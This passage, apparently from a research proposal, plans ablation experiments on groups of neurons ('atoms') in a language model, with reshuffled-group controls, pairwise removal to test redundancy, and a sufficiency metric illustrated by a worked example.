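Removing group A lowers the arithmetic score by 12 points in both outcomes. In the first, the contrast between the groups is 10 − (−7) = 17, so they affect different abilities. In the second, it is 1 − 1 = 0, so group A is simply more important overall, which could happen if it contained outliers.

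Reshuffled groups would be a stronger control here than random neurons. To make them, we swap the same 29,376 neurons between the 64 groups, but only exchange neurons that are in the same layer and have similar activations. Each reshuffled group then matches the original in size, layers and scale, but lacks the shared time course. With 100 reshufflings, we can check whether the real groups produce larger contrasts than nearly all of the reshuffled ones. Running all 6,464 versions of the masking on 46 tasks would take a lot of computation, but a few tasks per area would be enough for a first attempt.

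The 46 tasks might miss what an atom does. For example, an atom could be active mainly in dialogue, which none of the tasks tests. So we should also mask each group while the model reads new text, and compare how much worse it predicts the next token where the atom is strongly active with how much worse it does elsewhere. Masking a group that matters for dialogue should mostly hurt predictions in dialogue. We would choose the positions to compare using recordings from the intact model, and use the reshuffled groups as the control again.

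Removing groups in pairs would also test for redundancy, since removing either group alone could be harmless if the other takes over. If removing group A lowers the score by 1 point, removing group B lowers it by 1 point and removing both lowers it by 12, the extra 10 points show that the groups can replace each other. There are 2,016 pairs, so it makes sense to begin with those whose atoms are most similar, including the ones that Ren and colleagues interpret as redundant.

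We could also remove the pattern itself and leave the neurons in place. We first run the model normally on a text and estimate how active the atom is at each token. In a second pass, we subtract the atom's contribution from every neuron with a nonzero coefficient for it. Unlike masking a single group, this also changes neurons that have small coefficients for the atom and belong to other groups.

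Finally, we can test whether groups are sufficient. Hanna and colleagues measure this as

F = (m_kept − m_alternative) / (m_intact − m_alternative)

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. For m_kept, the chosen parts keep their normal values and everything else gets values from the alternative prompt. If the intact model's preference is 4, the alternative prompt gives −4 and keeping three groups gives 2, then F is 6/8, or 0.75. On its own, this would repeat the problem with the retention test in GPT-2, where more neurons nearly always meant a better score. The useful comparison is with three reshuffled groups of the same size. If those also reach 0.75, the model needs that many neurons but not those particular groups.
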